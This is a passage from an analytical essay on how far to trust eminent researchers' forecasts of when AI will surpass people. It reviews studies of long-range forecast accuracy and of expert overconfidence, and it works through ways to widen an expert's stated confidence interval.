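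In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer tried to repeat part of the scoring with a language model, using a single newspaper article by Asimov. The model found 10 of the 14 predictions Arb had identified and scored 7 of those 10 the same way as Arb's scorers. Where they differed, the model was generally harsher. This is a very small sample, but the disagreement on three predictions suggests that judging a prediction "right" or "wrong" is as uncertain as deciding how to treat the ambiguous cases.

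Spicer also notes that this kind of scoring is debated and cites a rival analysis by Dan Luu, which found much lower accuracy. Luu scored the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, counting a prediction as correct only if it was true as written. None of those with enough checkable predictions got more than about 10% right. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor known for his forecasts of accelerating progress, scored 7% on a list of predictions for which his admirers had credited him with 86%. Unlike strict scorers, lenient ones count a prediction as correct if something roughly like it exists or if it came true a year or two late. Karnofsky cites two other studies of predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. Those for 2009 were true about as often as false, but of those for 2019, almost three times as many were false as true.

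Lenient scoring can make almost any forecaster look accurate. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Solid B+ for Prediction*, about 80% of the predictions that H. G. Wells published in 1901 were at least partly right. That figure would be a good deal lower if it counted only the predictions that were entirely right.

Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about the purpose of measuring accuracy. Karnofsky wants to know whether thoughtful people can say anything useful about the world in fifty years, and a 45% success rate on surprising claims suggests they can. Luu wants to know whose methods to trust, and a futurist who is wrong nine times in ten and never changes method gives readers reason to distrust that method. Luu found better forecasters among people with deep knowledge of their industry. Steve Yegge, a software engineer, got about half of nine predictions right as written, and Microsoft's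 leaders in the 1990s described the coming importance of the internet very accurately. But Luu picked these people from memory because they had done well, so their records are weak evidence about insiders in general.

### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. The list is a better test than the novelists' essays because it is complete, has a deadline and includes something like a probability.

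Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight technical experts to grade 100 technology forecasts. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 one that had not happened yet, 4 one that was wrong, and 5 one that made the judge wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average grade was 2 or lower, and about 45 met that standard. The judges gave good grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and of computers throughout business, and poor grades to those of human hibernation and of mining with nuclear explosions.

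Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts is open to interpretation. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, considered whether this could mean something weaker than a 90% chance for each item, and found evidence against that reading in the book's next list. It contains 25 less likely innovations, which Kahn and Wiener called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 are probabilities between 17% and 83%, so if those items were less likely, the first hundred must have been above 83%.

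The Brier score is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and the result, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. At 90% for every item, with 45 of 100 coming true, Kahn and Wiener's list scores 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9², which is 0.45. Giving every item 50% would have scored 0.25. Kahn and Wiener chose their subjects with some skill, since many of the innovations did arrive, but their overconfidence made the list score worse than uninformed guesses of 50%.

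The accuracy of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts varied greatly by field. In a shorter summary of the study, Albright put computers and communication at about 80% correct and every other field at 50% or less, and asked whether steady trends such as Moore's had made computing easier to predict. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from their data. This is the most encouraging result for AI forecasters, but the computing items on Kahn and Wiener's list were mostly uses for machines that already existed in 1967, which makes them closer to Moore's kind of forecast than to Simon's.

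### What Muehlhauser's search turned up

Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, looked for studies of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and reported in 2019 that it was hard to learn much from any of them. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991, which is true or false depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people or billions. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities. Almost nobody recorded what an ordinary educated person would have guessed at the time, so we can't tell whether a forecast was hard. Most forecasters also had little reason to expect that anyone would check.

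He also paid for a new study, Mullins (2018), *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*. Analysts took 761 usable forecasts from 16 official and professional reports, on subjects from population to technology, and were able to check 435 of them. A forecast passed if its error was no more than 30% of the predicted waiting time, so a ten-year forecast made in 1990 passed if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. If the forecaster had given a range of dates, the event had to fall within that range. This test is more lenient than requiring the exact date, but only 152 forecasts passed, or 35%. The rate for technology forecasts alone was 37%.

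Under Mullins's test, Hinton's mid-2023 forecast of "5 to 20 years" would count as correct if AI surpassed people at any time from mid-2028 to mid-2043. If he had said "10 years", the median that the lognormal curve gives for that range, the forecast would count as correct only if it happened between mid-2030 and mid-2036.

The forecasting method made the largest difference. Forecasts that extended a measured trend passed 48% of the time, compared with 16% (10 of 61) for forecasts that came from asking experts. Nearly all of the expert forecasts came from one study that the RAND Corporation published in 1964. Asking experts is the closest method in these records to a panel of scientists giving dates, and it did worst of any method with more than a handful of forecasts. Some of the forecasts failed because they were vague. For example, the RAND panel predicted that soldiers would have a light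 rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had entered service in 1942. Kreling's *Should we trust the oracle?* describes a similar panel from 1969 whose members reviewed their own predictions years later and found them over-optimistic. Many had lost faith in the exercise.

### How often, and in which direction

Four samples with different forecasters and scoring rules give similar success rates. Fewer than half of Wise's predictions had come true or were on the way to it by 1976. Albright's judges rated about 45% of predictions correct, Mullins's analysts 35%, and the three novelists together got 44% of their clear cases right. When a well-informed person says a technology will arrive by a certain date, a listener who knows nothing else could reasonably start by giving it a 35 to 50% chance. Albright's figures might justify a higher chance for computing, and Mullins's might justify a lower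 one for dates from expert panels. Hinton's probability of 0.5 for AI smarter than people within 20 years is at the top of the 35 to 50% range, so on this evidence it needs little correction, though it would need a lot if read as a 90% forecast.

Mullins found that forecasts came out too early about as often as too late, and so did Fye and colleagues. But Mullins measured the gap between the predicted date and the date the event happened, which leaves out events that still haven't happened. The forecasts of those events, such as human hibernation or a factory on the Moon, were the most premature. Including them tilts the balance towards forecasts that were too early, which agrees with Kreling's panel, Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 and the view in Scientific American that almost every new technology takes longer than science-fiction writers imagine. Kelvin and Rutherford erred the other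 way, but they were denying that something would happen, and lists of coming innovations seldom include forecasts of that kind. The evidence that forecasts come too early therefore applies to Hinton, Hassabis and Legg, who give dates, but has little bearing on LeCun.

None of the samples consists of eminent scientists forecasting their own field. The novelists wrote to entertain, did little research and gave no probabilities. Kahn and Wiener were professional forecasters, but they covered everything from weapons to agriculture. Hinton has spent his career on the one technology he is forecasting, and in 2023 he said he lacked confidence in his dates, whereas Kahn and Wiener expressed no such doubt about theirs. These differences suggest he should do better than they did, but Wise's results are a reason for caution, since accuracy had at best a weak connection with general technical expertise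 and none with expertise in the subject of the forecast.

Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of a technology than at predicting the technology itself. "AI will surpass people" is a forecast about the technology, while "AI will take control" is a forecast about its effects, so a famous researcher's date for AI taking control deserves a larger discount than their date for AI surpassing people.

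## Whether eminence goes with forecasting accuracy

Wise compared experts with non-experts and found that expertise mattered little. But thousands of people are experts on neural networks, and Hinton and Bengio stand out because they are among the most honoured. Anyone weighing their timelines therefore also needs to know whether the most highly regarded experts forecast better than their less famous colleagues.

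### Studies of standing and accuracy

The best-known study of this question, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), found that more prominent experts were less well calibrated than obscure ones. Tetlock measured prominence by counting mentions on Google. He recruited 284 people who made a living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. Over nearly two decades they gave about 82,000 probabilities for outcomes such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or hold steady. As a group they did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple formulas that extended recent trends. Doctorates, long experience and access to secret information made almost no difference.

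Tetlock put much of this down to overconfidence. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many small ones, and journalists prefer guests who take definite positions. This applies only partly to AI, because Tetlock's famous experts were known for their opinions, while Hinton is known for research that other scientists tested. But journalists still choose which of Hinton's remarks to print, and they soon stopped mentioning the doubts he attached to his 2023 range of 5 to 20 years. Tetlock later wrote that his experts' accuracy fell towards chance about five years ahead, where Hinton's range begins.

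Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011), in *Expert Status and Performance*, measured standing by peer ratings in six workshops in Australia and New Zealand, with 123 specialists in subjects such as public health, animal disease and frog ecology. The specialists briefly described their careers, then privately rated themselves and each other from 0 to 10 on how well they would answer questions about the subject. The answers were numbers that the organisers knew and the specialists did not, for example from unpublished experiments.

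The specialists largely agreed on who the best experts were, even in groups of near-strangers who had heard each other speak for about a minute. Their ratings predicted accuracy poorly, and the correlation was not statistically significant in any workshop. Burgman and colleagues conclude that one cannot identify the most accurate people by their standing.

Their figures are still consistent with a weak effect. Each workshop had only 13 to 25 people, too few to detect one. Pooling all six workshops, weighted by size, gives a correlation of about 0.19 between rating and accuracy, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. That narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, standing explains less than 4% of the differences in accuracy.

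DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked for forecasts in *Predicting Experimental Results*, whereas Burgman's questions already had answers. They paid thousands of online workers to alternate between pressing two keys for ten minutes, under different incentives. They then asked 208 academic experts to predict how hard people would work under 15 of them. Citations, academic rank, field and experience with similar experiments did not correlate with accuracy. The experts as a group predicted the numbers better than non-experts, but they were no better at ranking the incentives from weakest to strongest.

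Later, larger studies have reached similar results. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had produced results. Academics were slightly more accurate than non-academics, but expertise in the particular field did not improve accuracy. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports that the scientists' predictions were never consistently better than simple rules of thumb and were often worse. The scientists also overestimated how well their own field's methods work. If AI pioneers have a similar bias towards the technique they developed, the dates they predict for dangerous AI will tend to be too early.

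The studies conflict on whether more confident forecasters are more accurate. In DellaVigna and Pope's experiment they were somewhat more accurate, but in the later and larger sample they were less accurate. Hinton's admission that he gave his 2023 range "without much confidence" is therefore no reason to discount it.

Some kinds of standing did go with more accurate forecasts. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports tournaments in which teams of social scientists forecast monthly trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average the teams did no better than simple statistical models or a sample of 802 members of the public. Teams with scientific expertise in the subject they were forecasting did better than the others, as did teams that used simpler models and past data. According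 to UCLA Anderson Review, having published on the topic was associated with accuracy, but forecasters' belief in their own expertise was not.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* studied 76 experts on the Great Barrier Reef. Academic title, age and employer made no clear difference to the quality of their judgements, but the 54 who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not.

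Research on the exact question being forecast seems to be a better sign of accuracy than general eminence. For AI timelines, that means research on how fast AI improves. Most of Hinton's and LeCun's papers are about how to build and train neural networks. Bengio has also led an international scientific review of AI's risks, which is closer to the subject of his forecasts.

These studies suggest that a layperson would learn nearly as much from a competent but little-known researcher as from Hinton, though none of them includes a group of Turing Award winners. Most of them compare experts with one another, so they do not show that a layperson's own guess is as good as Hinton's.

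### When a famous success is a bad sign

Hinton's reputation rests partly on having been right when most of his colleagues were wrong. Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. Extreme events are rare, so careful forecasters seldom predict them, while people who overreact to every hint predict them often and are sometimes right.

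An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose forecasters are predicting inflation on a scale where 0 is the usual level and 95% of years fall between about −2 and 2. Each forecaster has an estimate that equals the true figure plus a random error. An ordinary forecaster's error varies as much as inflation does, so a careful one predicts half the estimate, while one who overreacts predicts the full estimate. Another careful forecaster has a better source, with errors half the size, and predicts 0.8 times the estimate. Inflation then comes out at 2.5, and the newspapers celebrate everyone who predicted more than 2.

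| Forecaster | Average squared error over all years | Chance of having predicted more than 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, ordinary information | 0.50 | 7% |
| Overreacts, ordinary information | 1.00 | 69% |
| Careful, better information | 0.20 | 50% |

If the three types are equally common, 55% of the celebrated forecasters are people who overreact, 40% have better information and 5% are ordinary careful forecasters. Over all years their average squared error is 0.66, compared with 0.57 for all forecasters, so the forecasters the newspapers celebrate are slightly less accurate than average.

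The result depends on the mix of forecasters. If nobody overreacted, 88% of the celebrated forecasters would have better information, so a famous success would be a very good sign that a forecaster was well informed. If nobody had better information, 91% would be people who overreact. A listener has to judge whether the experts in a given field differ more in what they know or in how boldly they forecast.

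Among economists, bold forecasters seem to be less accurate. Denrell (2013), in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, describes forecasts of interest rates and inflation collected by the *Wall Street Journal*. The forecasters closest to conventional wisdom were the most accurate overall, while those who became known for one or two bold successes were wrong more often than not. A trader writing for Daily Speculations objected that the data covered only mid-2002 to mid-2005, a short period for studying rare events, but Denrell and Fang also found the pattern in two laboratory experiments.

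### The early backers of neural networks

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun kept working on neural networks through the 1990s and 2000s and won over most of their colleagues after 2012, when a network built by Hinton and two of his students won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin.

Part of Denrell and Fang's argument applies to eminent AI researchers. Many researchers backed other unpopular ideas just as stubbornly but did not become eminent. Some people backed neural networks too soon. In 1958 the *New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected the perceptron, an early neural network designed by Frank Rosenblatt, to lead to machines that could walk, talk and be conscious.

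People find it hard to allow for this kind of selection. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* reports an experiment in which people saw successful companies whose founders had all dropped out of college or had all graduated, then bet on a new company. Those who had seen the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a dropout's company, even though participants recognised that the examples were one-sided.

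But the success of neural networks was more than one lucky call, because the same approach went on to work for speech, translation, board games and written language, and could have failed at any of them. Someone who habitually overreacts would tend to expect advances too soon, whereas Hinton once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away and now thinks that was far too long. He has also expected advances too soon, as when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. On balance, his record looks more like that of someone with better information than that of someone who exaggerates.

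That record still cannot settle the argument about danger, because LeCun also bet on neural networks and was right. All three men deserve equal credit for that bet. It supports their shared view that neural networks can do far more than most experts once believed, but it gives no reason to prefer Hinton's view of the risks to LeCun's.

### What experts can learn from experience

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied the skill of people such as firefighters, agreed in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) on when to trust an expert's intuition. The expert's surroundings must be regular enough that the same signs usually lead to the same results, and the expert must have had long practice with quick, clear feedback. Chess players and firefighters meet both conditions, but people who pick shares or forecast politics years ahead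 do not. Kahneman and Klein also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy.

These conditions help explain why experience matters in some fields and not in others. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, as Burgman and colleagues note, and their judgement improves with practice. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* reports that experts with longer careers were more accurate at grading a dried fruit used in Chinese medicine, while educational background made no difference. These experts judge the same kind of fruit again and again, by signs such as size and colour.

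An AI timeline combines several judgements, and the conditions hold for some of them much better than for others.

| Judgement | Feedback the researcher gets | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a change to a network will improve it | Within hours to months, many times over | Yes |
| How much better next year's systems will be | Once a year or so, and only if the researcher wrote the forecast down | Partly, while spending and computing power grow steadily |
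| When AI will surpass people | None so far | No |
| Whether people will keep control of such AI | Only from tests and incidents with weaker systems | No |

A person can make a ten-year forecast and wait for the result only three or four times in a career, which is too few to learn from. Hinton also no longer sees new systems early, as Hassabis and Legg still do, because he left Google in 2023. Seeing systems early helps with forecasts a year or two ahead.

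### Whether to defer at all

If eminence is such a weak guide to accuracy, listeners might decide to ignore the experts and work out their own timeline. *Why should I have opinions about AI timelines*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives arguments for and against deferring to experts. The arguments for deferring are that the world is too complicated for anyone to think everything through, and that experts know things an outsider cannot work out alone. The arguments against are that the experts disagree, and that the field is too new for anyone to know who the real experts are. The post's author had half-jokingly considered rolling a die to choose a forecaster and planning a career around that person's date.

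The post points out that nobody can defer neutrally. People may trust the heads of AI companies for their inside information, or superforecasters for their record on other questions. Its author now recommends "mindful" deference, which means learning enough about the subject to understand why the experts hold their views.

*Dangers of deference* (2022) argues that a borrowed opinion comes without the reasoning behind it, so the borrower cannot revise it properly when new evidence appears. For example, someone who simply adopted "5 to 20 years" in 2023 could not tell whether a system released in 2025 should shorten or lengthen that range.

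In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a novice can reasonably use to choose between two experts who disagree: the arguments each expert gives, the number of other experts who agree, the appraisals and credentials each has received, signs of interest or bias, and past record. He thought past record might be the best of these. He also argued that extra supporters count for little if they would have agreed with the leading expert whatever that person said.

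Credentials do not help a novice choose between Hinton and LeCun, since they shared the same award. A novice can follow some of their arguments, but not the technical ones that much of the dispute depends on. Neither has a scored record of forecasting dates. Under Goldman's test, a novice therefore has good reason to believe both of them about neural networks, but no strong reason to believe one over the other about danger.

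Some AI safety researchers set a stricter test, deferring only to people who have a visible record in the exact subject, come from a field that reliably rewards being right, keep making arguments that prove correct, or are honest and much cleverer than the listener. Mathematicians meet this test when they talk about mathematics, because their colleagues can check a proof. Machine learning rewards researchers for being right about what works, because they can see whether a network improves, but not for being right about the dates they forecast, because nobody checks those.

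*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people should give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is clever and has thought about the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky was then saying that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, based his argument on Yudkowsky's earlier forecasts. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) by 2010, and thought it would probably destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build AI more capable than people, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he expected a few programmers with little computing power to make the decisive breakthrough, but recent progress has needed enormous amounts of computing power.

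Garfinkel admitted that he had deliberately picked bad examples and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first forecast. Like the lists of famous errors about flight, this list therefore cannot give a failure rate. It is better evidence of a habit, because each forecast was dramatic and confident and concerned the belief that guided Yudkowsky's work at the time.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that anyone who says something new will have a mixed record, and that cautious people look better only because they make few big claims. He proposed correcting Yudkowsky's figures for overconfidence and giving the corrected view a good deal of weight. In his example, Yudkowsky gives a set of claims a 90% chance of being true and the listener gives it 10%. The listener halves Yudkowsky's 90% to 45% and gives it a weight of 0.3, which results in 0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%, or 20.5%.

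A listener who preferred to discount the person could keep the 90% and halve the weight to 0.15, which gives nearly the same answer, 22%. For a single probability like this one, it matters little whether the listener discounts the forecast or the forecaster, as long as they do it only once.

The weight matters far more when a forecaster is almost certain. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave the example of work to prevent pandemics. If AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, that work helps in only one possible future in 10,000, so it has one ten-thousandth of its full value. If the chance is below 50%, the work loses less than half its value. Someone who starts at 50% and gives the 99.99% forecast a weight of 0.3 would estimate a 35% chance of survival, which leaves the work with about a third of its full value. With a weight of 0.9, the chance of survival is 5% and the work has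 a twentieth of its full value.

Ngo and Garfinkel were partly arguing about different skills. Garfinkel accepted that Yudkowsky was unusually original but said this was a separate matter from whether to trust his probabilities. Wei Dai, a long-standing contributor to these debates, made a similar distinction in a discussion of *The problem of graceful deference* (2025). He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background to AI risk, but that people had been wrong to defer to him about what to do.

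### The case for giving pioneers extra weight

Garfinkel thinks people should usually defer somewhat more to pioneers, if only because pioneers have had longer to think. But he cautions that pioneers may be attached to their theory, and may have been early only because they believed it before the evidence justified it. He thinks people who first dismissed a view and later accepted it have shown more open-mindedness.

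These cautions apply less to Hinton and Bengio than to Yudkowsky. Hinton and Bengio pioneered neural networks and became publicly alarmed about AI only after decades of building it. Any attachment to their own theory should have made them defend the technology, as LeCun does, so a warning from them is stronger evidence than the same warning from a lifelong critic.

Waiting for scientists to agree can also delay preparation for a danger. In *Science and speculation* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting, argues that science is slow because it admits only certain kinds of evidence, and that far-sighted individuals have often been decades ahead of it. She gives the example of Svante Arrhenius, who in 1896 first estimated how much carbon dioxide from human activity would warm the Earth, about 80 years before scientists reached a consensus. A government that wanted to prepare early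 for climate change would have had to listen to individuals like him.

Arrhenius is a selected example, since people who make such arguments rarely mention scientists whose early warnings proved wrong. He was also wrong about the timing, expecting atmospheric carbon dioxide to take about 3,000 years to double, when it has already risen by about half since the industrial revolution. Someone who trusted him completely would have correctly expected warming but seen no urgency to act.

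The philosopher Dan Williams makes a similar distinction for AI in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). He thinks it would be wrong to dismiss the prospect of imminent superintelligence, partly because AI pioneers and people with impressive forecasting records take it seriously. But he separates claims about AI's direction from claims about its speed and scale. A pioneer's opinion deserves extra weight on direction, where decades of experiments have tested it. On speed, the studies of standing and accuracy give little reason to weight Hinton's date more heavily than another well-informed researcher's.

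## How far to widen an expert's interval

In 2023 Bengio gave a 90% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years for reaching human-level AI. A reader who trusts his knowledge of AI still has to decide whether to believe the 90%. Researchers have compared thousands of confidence intervals with the true answers, and most groups, including experts, gave intervals that were much too narrow.

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The trouble with overconfidence*, distinguish this fault, overprecision, from overestimating one's own performance and overrating oneself compared with others, which people also call overconfidence. They found overprecision the most persistent of the three. On easy tasks, for example, people tend to underestimate how well they have done, but they do not generally become too cautious about the precision of their answers.

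### What expertise adds

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, tested whether experts give better intervals than novices. They asked 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology (IT) workers the same 40 questions. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group knew one subject well and the other badly. For each question, participants gave a low and a high value that they were 90% confident the true answer lay between. The researchers told them to expect about four misses in 40, but participants missed about 24 on average.

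The experts' intervals contained the truth only slightly more often than the novices' did. On questions about percentages, such as the share of students who were graduates, the hit rates were 44% for experts and 41% for novices. On questions about quantities, they were 43% and 36%. But the experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth, and on the percentage questions they were also narrower. The experts had used their extra knowledge to give more precise answers, which cancelled most of the gain in hit rate.

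McKenzie and his co-authors then asked 136 other students to guess these results. The students expected the experts' hit rate to be 75%, far above the actual 44%, but their guess for novices, 48%, was about right. People probably overestimate AI researchers' hit rates too. Bengio's knowledge is a good reason to expect the middle of his range to be closer to the truth than a layperson's guess, but it does little to justify his 90% confidence in that range.

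### Specialists on questions from their own work

Expert panels run by risk analysts at Delft University of Technology are a better test than quiz questions about a university, which are far from an engineer's daily work. Since about 1990, the analysts have asked specialists about nuclear safety, volcanoes, flood defences and many other subjects. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes 45 of these panels, with 521 experts and 67,001 separate estimates. For each quantity, the experts gave a median and the two ends of a 90% interval. The analysts included some questions from the same field whose answers they already knew or would soon learn, and scored the experts on those.

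The score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least as badly through bad luck. In an example from Colson and Cooke (2018), *Expert Elicitation*, a well-calibrated expert who gives 90% intervals for ten questions has about a 1% chance of missing four or more and a 0.2% chance of missing five or more. Colson and Cooke also examined 33 panels from 2006 to 2015, in which only 87 of about 320 experts scored above 5%, the usual threshold in statistics. About a third scored below 0.01%. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the count to 530 experts and found about three-quarters below the threshold. Their intervals were not all necessarily too narrow, because experts whose medians are consistently too high or too low also score poorly.

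Two studies measured overprecision in the earlier Delft panels. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, analysed about 5,000 of the 90% intervals and found that overconfidence differed significantly between panels, experts and questions. Lin and Wang (2009), in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, worked out how wide 4,562 of the intervals should have been by comparing the average error each panel's intervals implied with the average error the panel made. On average the intervals were 0.54 times as wide as they should have been, so they needed widening by a factor of about 1.85. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 90% interval that narrow contains the truth about 63% of the time.

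The panels varied a great deal. Specialists on the safety of composite materials gave intervals that were slightly too wide, and those who estimated office rents, option prices and temperatures in buildings came fairly close to the right width. A few panels, however, should have given intervals about five times as wide. An AI timeline might resemble either group, although people who estimate rents can draw on many past rents, and human-level AI has never arrived before.

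### Physicists, finance chiefs and a pandemic

Physicists also give intervals, because they report a likely error with each measurement of a constant of nature. Youden observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* that when two laboratories measured the same constant, their results almost always differed by a large multiple of their stated errors. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff counted how often a new result lay more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, which should happen about 2% of the time. They found that new and more precise results often lay outside the old error bars. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 kilometres per second for the speed of light, give or take 4. The true value is about 299,792, so he was wrong by four times his stated error.

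Finance chiefs did worse when forecasting the stock market. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) covers ten years of surveys in which American finance chiefs gave an 80% interval for the market's return over the next year. The return fell inside the interval in only 36% of more than 13,300 forecasts. The executives who gave the narrowest intervals also tended to be too sure about their own companies. The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same return, and ten years contain only about 40 such returns, which overlap.

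Experts did little better with an event that was already under way. In April 2020, 140 British experts gave ranges for four figures about the Covid-19 pandemic by the end of that year. Each range was meant to have a 75% chance of containing the true figure, but on average only 1.8 of the four (45%) did. Members of the public did worse. The experts mostly underestimated how bad the pandemic would be, and because all four figures depended on its course, one misjudgement could make several ranges wrong. One misjudgement about AI progress could likewise make a researcher's forecasts of several milestones wrong.

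### Why weather forecasters do better

Some professions show little overprecision. The textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* cites evidence of little or no overconfidence among expert bridge players, professional oddsmakers and forecasters at the US National Weather Service, all of whom get regular feedback on their judgements. In the 1970s Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler tested weather forecasters on intervals for the next day's highest and lowest temperatures. The 50% intervals contained the true temperature about 54% of the time and the 75% intervals about 79%, so they were, if anything, slightly too wide.

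Weather forecasters meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition, and they also have long records of what the weather did in similar situations. Feedback alone is not enough to give forecasters accurate probabilities. Professional economic forecasters also see how their forecasts turn out, and they have answered a quarterly American survey, now run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, since 1968. On average they have given a probability of about 53% to outcomes that happened 23% of the time. A plausible reason is that economists get only a handful of results a year from an economy that keeps changing, while the physics of the atmosphere stays the same. Forecasters of human-level AI are worse placed than the economists because they have had no results yet.

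Training can also help. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 1982 experiment in which auditors estimated the balances in company accounts. After detailed training in probability, their 98% intervals contained the true balance 93% of the time, and their 50% and 80% intervals were, if anything, too wide. Experts in some professions may even be underconfident. In *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) notes that some scholars think a risk-averse professional culture makes national security officials underconfident, though others disagree. The dispute is hard to settle from individual cases, since a general who gave a 70% chance of victory and then lost may still have judged the odds correctly.

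### Calibrated intervals and useful ones

A wide interval does not show that its author is well calibrated. Widening an interval raises the chance that it contains the truth, but people who know less need wider intervals and seldom widen them enough. In McKenzie's experiment, the novices gave wider intervals than the experts on the percentage questions, but their intervals did not contain the truth more often. When Hinton said he would not rule out a year or two, or 100 years, he may have been unusually honest about what anyone can know, or he may have known less about the question than someone who gave a narrower range.

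An interval can contain the right answer and still tell the listener little. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000, after one estimate of $480,000 to $520,000 and another of $200,000 to $800,000. Only the wide estimate was correct, yet many buyers would have found the narrow one more useful. The LessWrong post *The case for overconfidence is overstated* shows why a hit rate is a bad target by itself. Someone rewarded for a hit rate of exactly 90% could give nine intervals from zero to infinity and a tenth that is certain to miss.

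People who give intervals seem to aim for usefulness as well as accuracy, so a narrow interval need not reflect a mistaken belief about the odds. Researchers who tell a journalist "5 to 20 years" may be trying to give an answer the public can use. The listener still has to widen the interval, because 90% confidence in it is too high whatever the motive.

A wide, honest interval can therefore deserve more trust and still have less effect on the listener's own estimate. Suppose a listener's median for AI surpassing people is 30 years from mid-2023, with a spread σ of 1.0 on the logarithmic scale, and an expert's median is 10 years. A standard way to combine two independent estimates is to weight each by 1/σ², which favors the more precise one. If the listener accepts "5 to 20 years" as the expert's 90% interval, the expert's σ is 0.42 and the expert gets a weight of 0.85, which moves the listener's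 median to about 12 years. If the expert's σ is really 1.03 and the expert gives the correspondingly wider interval, the weight is 0.49 and the median moves only to about 18 years.

### Widening "5 to 20 years"

On the same lognormal curve as before, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations on either side of the median, and a 50% interval extends 0.674. If an expert's 90% intervals contain the truth half the time, the listener should multiply σ by 1.645 / 0.674, or 2.44. For "5 to 20 years", this raises σ from 0.42 to 1.03 and widens the 90% interval to roughly 2 to 54 years, or from spring 2025 to 2077 if counted from mid-2023.

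Other hit rates give other multipliers. An 80% interval reaches 1.282 standard deviations and a 36% one reaches 0.468, so the finance chiefs' multiplier is 2.74. The multiplier also depends on how the interviewer asks for the interval. Overcoming Bias' *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which experts first gave a realistic low value, high value and best guess, then rated their confidence that the range was right. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time, which gives a multiplier of 1.29. The trained auditors' 93% hit rate gives nearly the same multiplier, 1.28.

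The next table applies four of these corrections to the example. All the percentages are conditional on AI not having surpassed people by the end of 2026.

| Correction to σ | 90% interval, in years from mid-2023 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | After 2049 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 to 20 | 2% | 24% | 1% |
| 1.29 (experts who rated their own confidence) | 4 to 24 | 5% | 28% | 4% |
| 1.85 (Delft panels, Lin and Wang) | 3 to 36 | 7% | 29% | 12% |
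| 2.44 (half of 90% intervals correct) | 2 to 54 | 8% | 28% | 20% |
| 2.74 (finance chiefs) | 1.5 to 67 | 8% | 27% | 24% |

The correction matters little for 2030 and a great deal for very late dates, as does the choice between a 90% and a 50% reading. It also moves the listener's median, although the expert's stated median stays the same. After the listener rules out the years through 2026, their median is mid-2033 without a correction and autumn 2035 with a multiplier of 2.44.

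Bengio's choice between 90% and 95% confidence does not matter after this correction. If ranges like "5 to 20 years" contain the truth half the time, σ is 1.03 whatever probability the speaker attached. The listener therefore has to judge how often such ranges are right.

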